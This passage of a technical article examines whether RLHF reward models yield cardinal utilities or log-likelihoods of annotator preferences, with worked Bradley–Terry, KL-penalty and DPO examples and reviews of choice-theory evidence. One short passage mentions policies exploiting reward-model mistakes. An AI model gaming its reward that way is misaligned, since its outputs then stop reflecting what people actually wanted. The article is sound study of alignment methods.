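# Learned preference rewards as utilities or as log-likelihoods, and what each reading implies for the policy

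## Learning a reward from comparisons and optimising a policy against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It became widely known through the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of "post-training", which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Before RLHF, a model normally goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text, and then supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers that people have written.

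After training a model to imitate example answers, developers use human judgements because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer, whereas most people can say which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives these as the main reasons for collecting comparisons. Imitation can also reproduce people's mistakes. If half the population holds a misconception, a developer wants the model to know about it but not to assert it in half of its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to explain why training has to select among the behaviours a model has picked up.

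Standard RLHF has two steps. First, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a number, called the learned reward. Then further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high rewards. Researchers disagree about what kind of quantity the learned reward is, and the answer affects how the language model should behave after training.

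### From percentages to rewards

In this section, x is a prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is the learned reward. Annotators are people who say which of two answers is better. They may disagree, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so the data are best thought of as the percentage of choices that favour each answer.

In one example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Annotators choose A over B in 75% of comparisons, B over C in 75%, and A over C in 90%.

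The usual way of turning such percentages into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and also known, in the study of human choice, as the Luce choice rule. It assumes that each item has a positive strength p, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C fit the example exactly. A beats B with probability 9/12, B beats C with probability 3/4, and A beats C with probability 9/10. The learned reward is the natural logarithm of the strength, which makes r equal to 2.197 for A, 1.099 for B and 0 for C. In terms of rewards, the model becomes

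P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the first answer's reward minus the second's, and the function σ converts these log-odds into a probability. For example, if answer A wins against answer B three times for every loss, A's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.099.

This is a substantive assumption about annotators, because it means that two of the percentages determine the third. Odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C multiply to 9 to 1 for A over C, which is 90%. If annotators had chosen A over C in only 80% of comparisons, no three rewards would reproduce the data, and the fitted rewards would be a compromise. A cycle, in which most annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, fits even worse, because no set of rewards can predict the majority choice in every pair. Raheja and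 Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list such cycles among the ways real preferences break the model. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, and that is roughly enough for everyday use.

### The loss that fits the rewards

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced. Where the original layer predicted the next fragment of text, the new one reads the prompt and the answer and puts out a single number. Developers then fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters under which the recorded choices were most probable. For a comparison in which the annotator picked y_w and rejected y_l, the loss is

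loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises its average over the dataset.

For the pair A and B, let d be the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). A wins 75% of the time, so the average loss is −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d). The loss is 0.693 with no gap and 0.562 at a gap of 1.099. At a gap of 3 it rises to 0.799, because that gap predicts that A will win 95% of the time instead of 75%. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.75, which is zero when the predicted win rate equals the observed one. Minimising the loss therefore gives the gap that matches how often annotators choose A, and no term in the loss measures how good either answer is.

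The reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has compared. It does this by generalising from the comparisons it was trained on, which Liu and colleagues describe as limited and potentially biased observations.

The loss depends only on the gaps between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it. If we add 5, A, B and C have rewards of 7.197, 6.099 and 5, and all three predicted percentages stay the same. Giving C a reward of 0 was likewise a convention. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. If an answer to one prompt has a reward of 4 and an answer to a different prompt has a reward of 2, we can't tell from the comparisons that the first answer is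 better.

Doubling the rewards to 4.394, 2.197 and 0, however, would raise the predicted share of wins for A over B from 75% to 90%, which would not match the data. Within the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons therefore determine the rewards in units of log-odds, up to an added constant.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

A unit of log-odds is not necessarily a unit of value. Distinguishing two kinds of scale helps show what would make it one.

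On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. The numbers 2.197, 1.099 and 0 therefore convey the same thing as 100, 1 and 0, that A comes before B and B before C. Such numbers cannot meaningfully be averaged, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble offers even chances of prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the best prize from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, so an ordinal scale allows it, but the averages become 3 and 5 and the second gamble looks better.

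A cardinal utility is a scale of value on which the ratios of differences between options carry information, as well as their order. Only its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The standard way to construct one is to ask about gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries. Suppose a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, which gives only an order. To place Bangkok between the other two, we can offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they don't mind which they get. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The same preferences can be expressed with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1, or with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5.

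This procedure takes for granted that people value a lottery by its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the prizes, each multiplied by its probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what a person's preferences must be like for that to hold. They set four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
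- Transitivity: a person who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same chance of the same third prize replaces part of each.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries meet these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Utility is defined here as whatever numbers represent the person's preferences over lotteries, so anyone who obtains numbers another way still has to argue that they are utilities in this sense.

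Not everyone's preferences meet the axioms. The best-known violation is of independence, and the economist Maurice Allais described it in the early 1950s. In one version, a person draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and many of the same people now take the $2,500. The switch violates independence because the two options pay the same as each other on every ticket that changed, so no utility function represents both choices. Decision theorists still argue over whether such people are irrational or the axiom is too strong.

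The reward of answer B is exactly halfway between those of A and C. If rewards are cardinal utilities, an annotator should therefore be indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C. The strengths 9, 3 and 1 put the answers in the same order, but if they were the utilities, B would lie only a quarter of the way from C to A, and the annotator would accept a 25% chance of A, and otherwise C, in place of B. The comparisons in the example test neither claim, because each was between two definite answers. The 75% in those comparisons is a frequency of choices, whereas the three quarters in the holiday example is a chance of winning a prize.

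### The policy and the penalty

The second step of RLHF does involve gambles. A policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, where π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. This makes the policy a lottery with answers as prizes. The simplest training objective is its expected reward, the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all answers. In the example, the policy that maximises this sum always gives answer A. In general, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the optimum puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward.

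Developers rarely optimise expected reward by itself, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy trained hard to raise its score may produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and that an unconstrained policy can collapse onto single high-reward answers. Developers therefore usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning.

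The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to an answer that the reference policy never gives. Subtracting it from the expected reward yields the KL-regularised objective:

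maximise over π: expected reward under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, developers optimise this objective with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each policy update.

With a fixed reward and no limit on which distributions the policy can represent, the objective has an exact solution:

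π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference policy, which then rises or falls according to the answer's reward.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), and put this into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what is left is

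β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_opt.

For the example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and β = 1. The probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), in the ratio 9:3:1. Dividing by 13 gives 69% for A, 23% for B and 8% for C. The table below compares this policy with two simpler ones (figures rounded).

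| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| A 69%, B 23%, C 8% | 1.775 | 0.308 | 1.466 |
| Always A | 2.197 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

Always giving A earns the most reward, but after the penalty it scores the same as the reference policy, and the mixed policy scores higher than both.

The result depends heavily on both β and the reference policy. At β = 0.5 the solution gives A 89% of the time, B 10% and C 1%; at β = 2 the shares are 52%, 30% and 17%. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches always giving A, and as β grows, it returns to the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, the solution at β = 1 gives A and B 37.5% each and C 25%, even though annotators prefer A to B three times out of four. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt again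 has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The unknown Z(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. The policy can then learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

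### Two readings of the same number

The loss fits r to predict which answer an annotator will pick, so a good fit gives accurate probabilities, whereas the objective treats higher values of r as better. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) point out in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that this is also a change from pretraining, where the language model is a probability distribution fitted to data and is not trained to maximise a reward.

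Many accounts of RLHF skip the change by calling the reward a utility from the start. Liu and colleagues treat comparisons as noisy observations of a "latent utility", which makes policy optimisation the natural use of an estimate of it. But in the example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A, B and C in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, which are the strengths behind the annotators' choices. If r is a utility, the 8% of answers that go to C are a loss accepted to stay close to the reference policy. Dumoulin and colleagues show that r can instead be the logarithm of a probability distribution implied by the annotator's choices, in which case C should get 8%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula in another way, with the reference policy as a prior, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward in that interpretation as specifying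 the log-likelihood.

If the learned reward is read as a cardinal utility, the policy should maximise its expected value. The log-likelihood reading treats the reward as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant and the factor β. The reward then describes either a distribution the policy should sample from or evidence for updating the reference policy.

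## The reward as a cardinal utility

Economists derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a theory of choice in which every option has a fixed value to the chooser and random noise disturbs each comparison. If annotators choose this way, the learned reward estimates that value, and it seems natural to call it a utility. But the derivation relies on assumptions about the noise and covers only choices between definite answers. A policy is a lottery over answers, so the utility reading also needs an assumption about how people rank lotteries.

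### Value plus noise

In a random utility model, a person who compares two answers acts as if each had a momentary score

U(y) = v(y) + ε(y)

and picks the answer with the higher score. The value v(y) stays the same from one comparison to the next, while the noise ε(y) takes a new random value each time. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

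To derive it, let d be the gap v(y) − v(y′). Answer y wins when ε(y′) is less than ε(y) + d. If ε(y) happens to equal t, the chance of this is exp(−exp(−(t + d))). Averaging over all values of t, weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)), gives

P(y beats y′) = ∫ exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)(1 + exp(−d))) dt

Substituting s = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−d))) for s from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), or σ(d). This is the Bradley–Terry model with the value v in place of the reward r.

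Duncan Luce derived the same rule in 1959 without noise terms, from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden made the Gumbel version, called the logit model, a standard tool of econometrics. John Yellott showed in 1977 that for choices among three or more options, Gumbel noise is the only independent and identically distributed noise that yields Luce's rule. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) identifies the RLHF reward model as a two-option logit model and traces DPO back to McFadden's work.

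*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lists several possible sources of the noise, including errors in perceiving the options, tastes that fluctuate from day to day, and differences between people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the model for RLHF from differences between people. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and then chooses deterministically, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the question. On that account, v is something like an average over a population, which raises further problems when annotators disagree.

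Rawat warns that a reward learned in this way is not a measure of welfare unless it has a structural interpretation, meaning a model of choice that says what the number stands for. For the utility reading, that model has four premises:

- One score: each answer to a prompt has a single value, and differences between these values drive every choice.
- Logistic noise: the difference between the two noise terms in a comparison follows a logistic distribution, as it does when both are Gumbel.
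- Equal spread: the noise varies by the same amount for every pair of answers and every prompt.
- Gambles: the values that explain choices between definite answers also rank lotteries over answers, by their expected value.

If each response has a single score v, and the noise in comparisons is logistic with equal spread, the learned reward estimates v. But v is a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense only if preferences over gambles also follow the expected value of v.

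### One score for each answer

If a single score drives every choice, the log-odds sum to zero around any cycle of answers, as they do from A to B to C and back to A in the running example. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that rewards reproducing the observed percentages exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers.

The condition can fail because annotators don't examine every pair equally closely. In Xing's model,

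observed log-odds = default + m × (true gap)

The true gap is the difference in value that the annotator would find after weighing all the relevant information. The multiplier m, which is zero or more, measures how much of that difference affects the choice when attention is limited. The default covers leanings unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the answer shown first. When m is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the data pass the cycle test and the learned reward is the true value multiplied by m. When m differs between pairs, the data generally fail the test.

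Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model either way, and Xing gives an example where the result is badly wrong. Three answers, here called D, E and F, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators can easily tell E from F but have trouble telling D from either. The table shows the calculation for a moderate noise level, with each pair compared equally often.

| Pair | True gap | Multiplier m | Annotators choose the better answer | Fitted model predicts |
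|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| D and F | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| E and F | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

Annotators favour the better answer in every pair, but the fitted rewards are 0.98 for D, 1.11 for E and 0 for F, so E, the second-best answer, ranks first. This happens because E has a large lead over F and D has a small lead over F, and the closest fit to all the comparisons places E above D. More comparisons of the same kind would make this wrong ranking more certain.

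Passing the cycle test doesn't prove that the score is a value, either. Suppose annotators are biased towards concise answers, and the strength of the bias depends only on the answer. The bias then adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, and these amounts cancel around every loop. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, and the learned reward includes the bias.

Xing also ran the test on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare outputs from two language models and vote for one. Here each score belongs to a whole model, not to a single answer. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no single score can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. In simulations with sampling noise alone, this share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than one run in a hundred.

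The failure is statistically clear but small. The best single score loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and some of that is sampling noise. The failure is also no longer significant at the 5% level if each tie counts as half a win. The votes pool many prompts and many people, so the cycles could come from pooling rather than uneven attention. For predicting votes, one score per model is a good approximation. It is harder to check how well one score per answer works for a single prompt, because few datasets compare the same answers often enough.

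### The shape of the noise

Even when each answer has a single score, the conversion of percentages into gaps in value depends on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone's 1927 model uses normal noise, while Bradley and Terry's implies logistic noise. Sun and colleagues attribute the choice of the logistic to a somewhat better fit in practice and to mathematical convenience. The table shows the gap under each model for a given percentage, as a multiple of the gap for a 75% preference.

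| Share choosing the better answer | Logistic noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The two models agree closely on mild preferences but diverge on near-unanimous ones. Suppose a developer can either repair one answer that 99.9% of annotators reject or improve five other answers, each by a step that 75% of annotators favour. If the noise is logistic, the repair is worth more, because it equals about 6.3 of the smaller improvements. If the noise is normal, the five improvements are worth more. Anyone who maximises expected reward therefore has to choose between the two models.

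Comparisons provide little evidence about which side is right. In the running example, the two 75% figures imply that A beats C in 91.1% of comparisons under normal noise and 90% under logistic noise. Even if both 75% figures were known exactly, distinguishing between these rates would take well over two thousand comparisons of A with C. But Sun and colleagues note that each answer in a preference dataset typically appears in a single comparison, so the reward model has to estimate percentages by pooling similar answers.

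Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, offer some evidence against the logistic shape. They asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two answers, and the amounts clustered more tightly, with thinner tails, than in a logistic distribution. But the amounts came from more than 25,000 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model only describes the noise around each pair's utility gap. Amounts pooled across pairs with different gaps need not follow a logistic distribution, even if the model is correct.

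The shape of the noise can affect the order of the answers as well as the gaps between them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues restate a well-known result in choice theory: without any assumption about the noise, choice percentages reveal no preferences. In their example, a person chooses between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates, and they take the sure thing on 60% of occasions. On the other occasions they may prefer the gamble strongly, and the gamble's utility, averaged over all occasions, is higher by about 0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure thing.

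Sun and colleagues think the exact shape of the reward matters less than this suggests, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same best answer. This argument works well for a system that writes several answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. It does not help a developer choose between one large repair and five small improvements, since both options put every pair of answers in the right order.

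### The same spread for every pair

Suppose the noise is logistic but has a spread s that can vary from pair to pair. The chance that y beats y′ is then

σ((v(y) − v(y′)) / s)

so a percentage reveals the gap in value divided by s. Fitting a single reward model to all prompts amounts to setting s to 1 everywhere.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two comparisons. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators reject the worse answer nearly every time in both, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as the same size. If they reject it 99.9% of the time, each reward gap is 6.9. But the gap in value could be 0.69 for the spelling error, with s = 0.1, and 69 for the medical advice, with s = 10. These values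 are invented, but they fit the annotators' choices exactly as well as two equal gaps do.

The opposite mistake, treating a large gap in value as a small one, is also possible. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error may win about half of its comparisons against a correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate implies that the two are nearly equal in value, although a careful reader would see a large gap. Xing's multiplier m, which is small when attention is low, plays the same role as 1/s, and the data determine only the product of m and the gap. When m is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to establish which answer is better.

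If s may take any value for each pair, the comparisons determine only the order of the values, not the distances between them. In the running example, values of 100, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce the 75%, 75% and 90% exactly, with multipliers of 0.011 for A and B, 1.099 for B and C, and 0.022 for A and C. Xing proves more generally that, without defaults, any values that agree with the majority on every pair can reproduce the data given suitable multipliers. The percentages therefore give distances only because the spread is assumed to be equal for every pair.

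Direct evidence that spreads differ comes from simpler tasks than judging text. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. As the gap grew, the most sensitive participant's consistency rose six times as fast as the least sensitive participant's. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite an analysis of risky choice in which Buschena and Zilberman found that the data favoured theories that reject expected utility if the noise was assumed to have the same spread everywhere. Once the spread could vary, no rival theory improved on expected utility.

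### From answers to gambles

Even if one score drives the choices and the noise is logistic with a constant spread, reading the reward as a cardinal utility still requires the premise about gambles. In the running example, B has the same expected reward as an even gamble between A and C, so the premise requires annotators to be indifferent between that gamble and B for certain.

Comparisons of definite answers cannot confirm this. An annotator who picks the higher of v(y) + ε(y) makes the same choices as one who picks the higher of exp(v(y) + ε(y)), because taking exponentials preserves the order. In the second description, the values are the strengths 9, 3 and 1, and the noise multiplies them instead of being added. If those are the utilities, the annotator should prefer the even gamble to B. Usage in the field is also unsettled. Sun and colleagues call the strength in the Bradley–Terry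 model the utility and r the log utility.

The size of such differences matters most when one outcome is very bad. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. The choice depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, measured on a scale that is valid for gambles, and not just on their order.

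A direct test would include gambles in the comparisons. Annotators could choose between a system that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C half the time. If they picked each about equally often, r would pass the test. If they usually picked the system that always gives B, B's utility would be closer to A's than r implies.

In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee did something like this with money. They offered people bets, treated the bets people accepted about half the time as points of indifference, and worked out utilities from those. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recount, in the remaining choices people picked the option with the higher utility more often as the difference in utility grew.

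This is the best evidence in the literature on noisy choice for the utility reading, because it connects choice frequencies to utilities derived from gambles. If the same pattern held for answers, the equal percentages for A over B and for B over C would point to equal gaps in utility. Equal gaps would match r and count against the values 9, 3 and 1, where the gaps are 6 and 2. But sums of money are easy to compare, and the pattern might not extend to prompts as different as a spelling correction and a medical question. Whitfill and Slocum mention deriving ratings from choices between lotteries as an idea for future work.

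### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model answers many prompts, so preferring one model to another involves weighing prompts against each other. Whitfill and Slocum treat a model as a list of lotteries, one for each prompt. They show that if a person's preferences over models meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a function r(x, y) such that the person ranks models by the expected value of r, summed over all prompts. The function is unique except that one can add a different constant for each prompt and multiply everything by a single positive factor. Because that factor is the same for all prompts, a gap of 5 in r on one prompt counts as much as five gaps of 1 on others.

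A cardinal utility over answers exists for anyone whose preferences meet the axioms, but Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal comparisons cannot identify it. They show that no training algorithm that uses only records of which answer is better can output the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about how much each prompt matters, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their records of comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that uses only these records must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

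Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one, the first model avoids a critical medical error, an advantage worth 100. On the other two, the second model is better on minor points worth 0.2 each. A count of wins favours the second model by two to one.

The theorem matters in practice because training can't find a model that is best on every prompt. A model has limited capacity, and the KL penalty keeps it near the reference policy, so improving it on some prompts can make it worse on others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 comparisons from a validation set through a run of DPO, the average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

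The theorem assumes that the records contain no noise, so defenders of the utility reading have a good reply. If choices follow a random utility model with logistic noise of equal spread, the developer who cares more about the first prompt would choose the better answer to it more consistently. Over repeated comparisons, the two developers' choice percentages would differ, and the learned rewards would reflect how much each cares. Repeated noisy choices therefore carry information about differences in utility, as long as both assumptions about the noise hold.

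Whitfill and Slocum have two answers. The first is that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair, which isn't enough to compute a percentage. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted to sparse comparisons can predict the percentages more and more accurately as the data grow, provided that the percentages vary smoothly with a numerical representation of the answers. The second answer, the contrast between the spelling error and the medical advice, is much stronger because it disputes the premise of equal spread, on which the reply depends.

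### Asking what an improvement is worth

If choices alone can't show how much better one answer is than another, developers could ask annotators directly. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the highest price they would pay to receive the better answer instead of the worse one, a standard method in economics called willingness to pay. Five annotators judged over 25,000 pairs of answers, taken from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and from Chatbot Arena. They reported that naming a price took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal.

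To train on these data, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss so that it penalized the squared error between two answers' difference in reward and the stated price.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on prices was correct in 91.7% and DPO in 33.3%. Cases where the annotator was indifferent counted as correct for both methods. The prices people state for single answers thus add up to something close to their overall preference, and match it more reliably than a count of wins does.

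Whitfill and Slocum also tested how well the two methods predicted prices held back from training, and the model trained on prices had a 56% lower squared error. This shows that the prices follow a pattern that a reward model can learn and that ordinary comparisons don't capture. The test somewhat favors that model, though, because the other had not learned to predict prices.

With full training of a 7-billion-parameter language model, training on prices and DPO favoured the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each comparison by its price raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Where the preferred answer was better only in style, DPO did better, at 66.7% against 55.6%. Training on prices thus shifted the model's gains from style to matters that annotators considered important, as it should if the prices measure importance.

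These prices may not measure utility. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. But a rich annotator and a poor one may name different prices for an improvement they value equally. To remove differences in overall scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, which assumes that every annotator cares equally about answers as a whole. The annotators never paid anything, although Whitfill and Slocum cite findings that stated and actual payments do not differ greatly. On a small set of pairs given to several annotators, agreement was about 67%.

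Prices also don't establish how people rank gambles. Suppose an annotator would pay $1 to move from C to B and another $1 to move from B to A. A risk-neutral annotator should be indifferent between B and an even gamble on A and C, but a risk-averse one could name the same two prices and still prefer B. Assuming that utility is linear in money excludes the second annotator, because it implies risk neutrality over money, and many people are not risk-neutral.

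### Timing the choices

Annotators' response times also give some information about the strength of their preferences, because people generally decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this regularity can replace assumptions about the noise.

Their main result concerns a single pair of options, A and B. Suppose annotators choose A in 75% of comparisons. B could still have the higher average utility if the minority who chose it did so because of very large differences in its favour, as in the example of the fluctuating attitude to risk. But large differences produce quick decisions, so those choices of B would come early. If at least as many choices of A as of B are made within any given decision time, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the distribution of the noise.

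If the noise is symmetric, response times can show which of two gaps is larger when the two comparisons share an answer. For a comparison in which the winner receives 75% of the choices, the relevant measure is the time by which a third of the winner's choices have been made, not the average time. A later time means a smaller gap. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times and choice percentages can together predict the percentage for a pair that nobody has compared.

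For the experiment with tilted bars, Xing calculated that a single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank uses response times to train reward models. Some annotators are faster than others, and long answers take longer to read, so the method compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. Within each group, it sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. It uses only the order of the times, and for a group with one comparison its loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry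 loss. On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

These methods measure how easily annotators can tell two answers apart, which is not always how much the difference matters. In the experiment with tilted bars, the two match by design, since a larger difference in angle is also easier to see. With language models, however, an annotator may reject a misspelt answer in a few seconds but need several minutes to find the error in a recommended dose. Sorting by speed would then treat the preference against the misspelt answer as stronger, even if the same annotator judged both pairs.

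## The reward as the log-density of what the annotator prefers

Defenders of either reading can accept that differences in learned reward are fitted log-odds of the annotators' choices. The density reading also claims that each answer has its own probability p*(y), that the annotator's choices derive from these probabilities, and that r is the logarithm of p* up to a constant. For A, B and C, p* is 69%, 23% and 8%, which are the strengths 9, 3 and 1 scaled to add up to 100%.

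This reading needs a premise about how p* gives rise to choices, but not one about gambles, because a policy can copy p* directly.

### From Luce's choice rule to a density

Luce's choice rule says that a person who picks one option from a set S picks y with probability

P(y from S) = p*(y) / (sum of p* over everything in S)

For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with p* as the strengths. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, note that two sets of values give the same rule exactly when one is a multiple of the other. So we can scale the values to sum to one and treat them as a probability distribution, which Dumoulin and colleagues call the annotator's implicit preference distribution.

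Their first theorem states that if the annotator's choices follow Luce's rule and r is the reward function that minimises the loss, then exp(r) is proportional to p*. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to represent log p*, and that each pair of answers has some chance of being compared.

The proof starts by splitting the loss in two. For any pair, the average loss equals the entropy of the annotator's choices, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The divergence is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree, so the total loss is lowest when, for every pair,

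exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))] = p*(y) / [p*(y) + p*(y′)]

Setting r = log p* achieves this, so the minimum exists. To find every other solution, multiply out both sides and cancel the term they share:

exp(r(y)) p*(y′) = exp(r(y′)) p*(y)

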